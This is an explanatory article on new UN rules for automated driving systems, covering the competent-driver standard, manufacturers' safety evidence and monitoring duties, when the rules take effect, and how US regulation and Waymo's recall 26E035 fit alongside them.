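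New global rules require an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life. They must support their claims with simulation, track tests and road trials, and show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. Once the vehicles are in service, manufacturers must monitor and report their performance, and the vehicles must record safety data.

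The standard of a "competent" driver is harder to apply to a handover than to a crash rate. A competent driver who loses sight of an officer waits, but the regulation would need a further test for how long a robotaxi may wait before asking for help. If the manufacturer proposes that limit, the outcome depends heavily on whether the auditor challenges it.

The regulation was probably not yet in force in late November 2026. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected it to take effect in January 2027. WAM gave a date about a month after the vote, but January is more likely because new regulations under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement normally take at least six months to enter into force. Countries in that agreement will accept one another's approvals, but the United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement,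 which does not provide for this.

The American vote does not by itself require Waymo or Tesla to submit a safety case to the federal government. Under the 1998 agreement, a country that votes for a regulation must consider adopting it but can decide not to. US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mainly cover equipment and crash protection, and don't need federal approval before sale. Waymo issued recall 26E035 because the cars' behaviour was a safety defect, and its filing lists no federal standard that they had breached.

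NHTSA gets much of its evidence after something has gone wrong, through crash reports, recall filings and requests for information. It can order a recall if a car repeatedly ignores police officers, but the manufacturer doesn't have to show beforehand how often the car obeys them.
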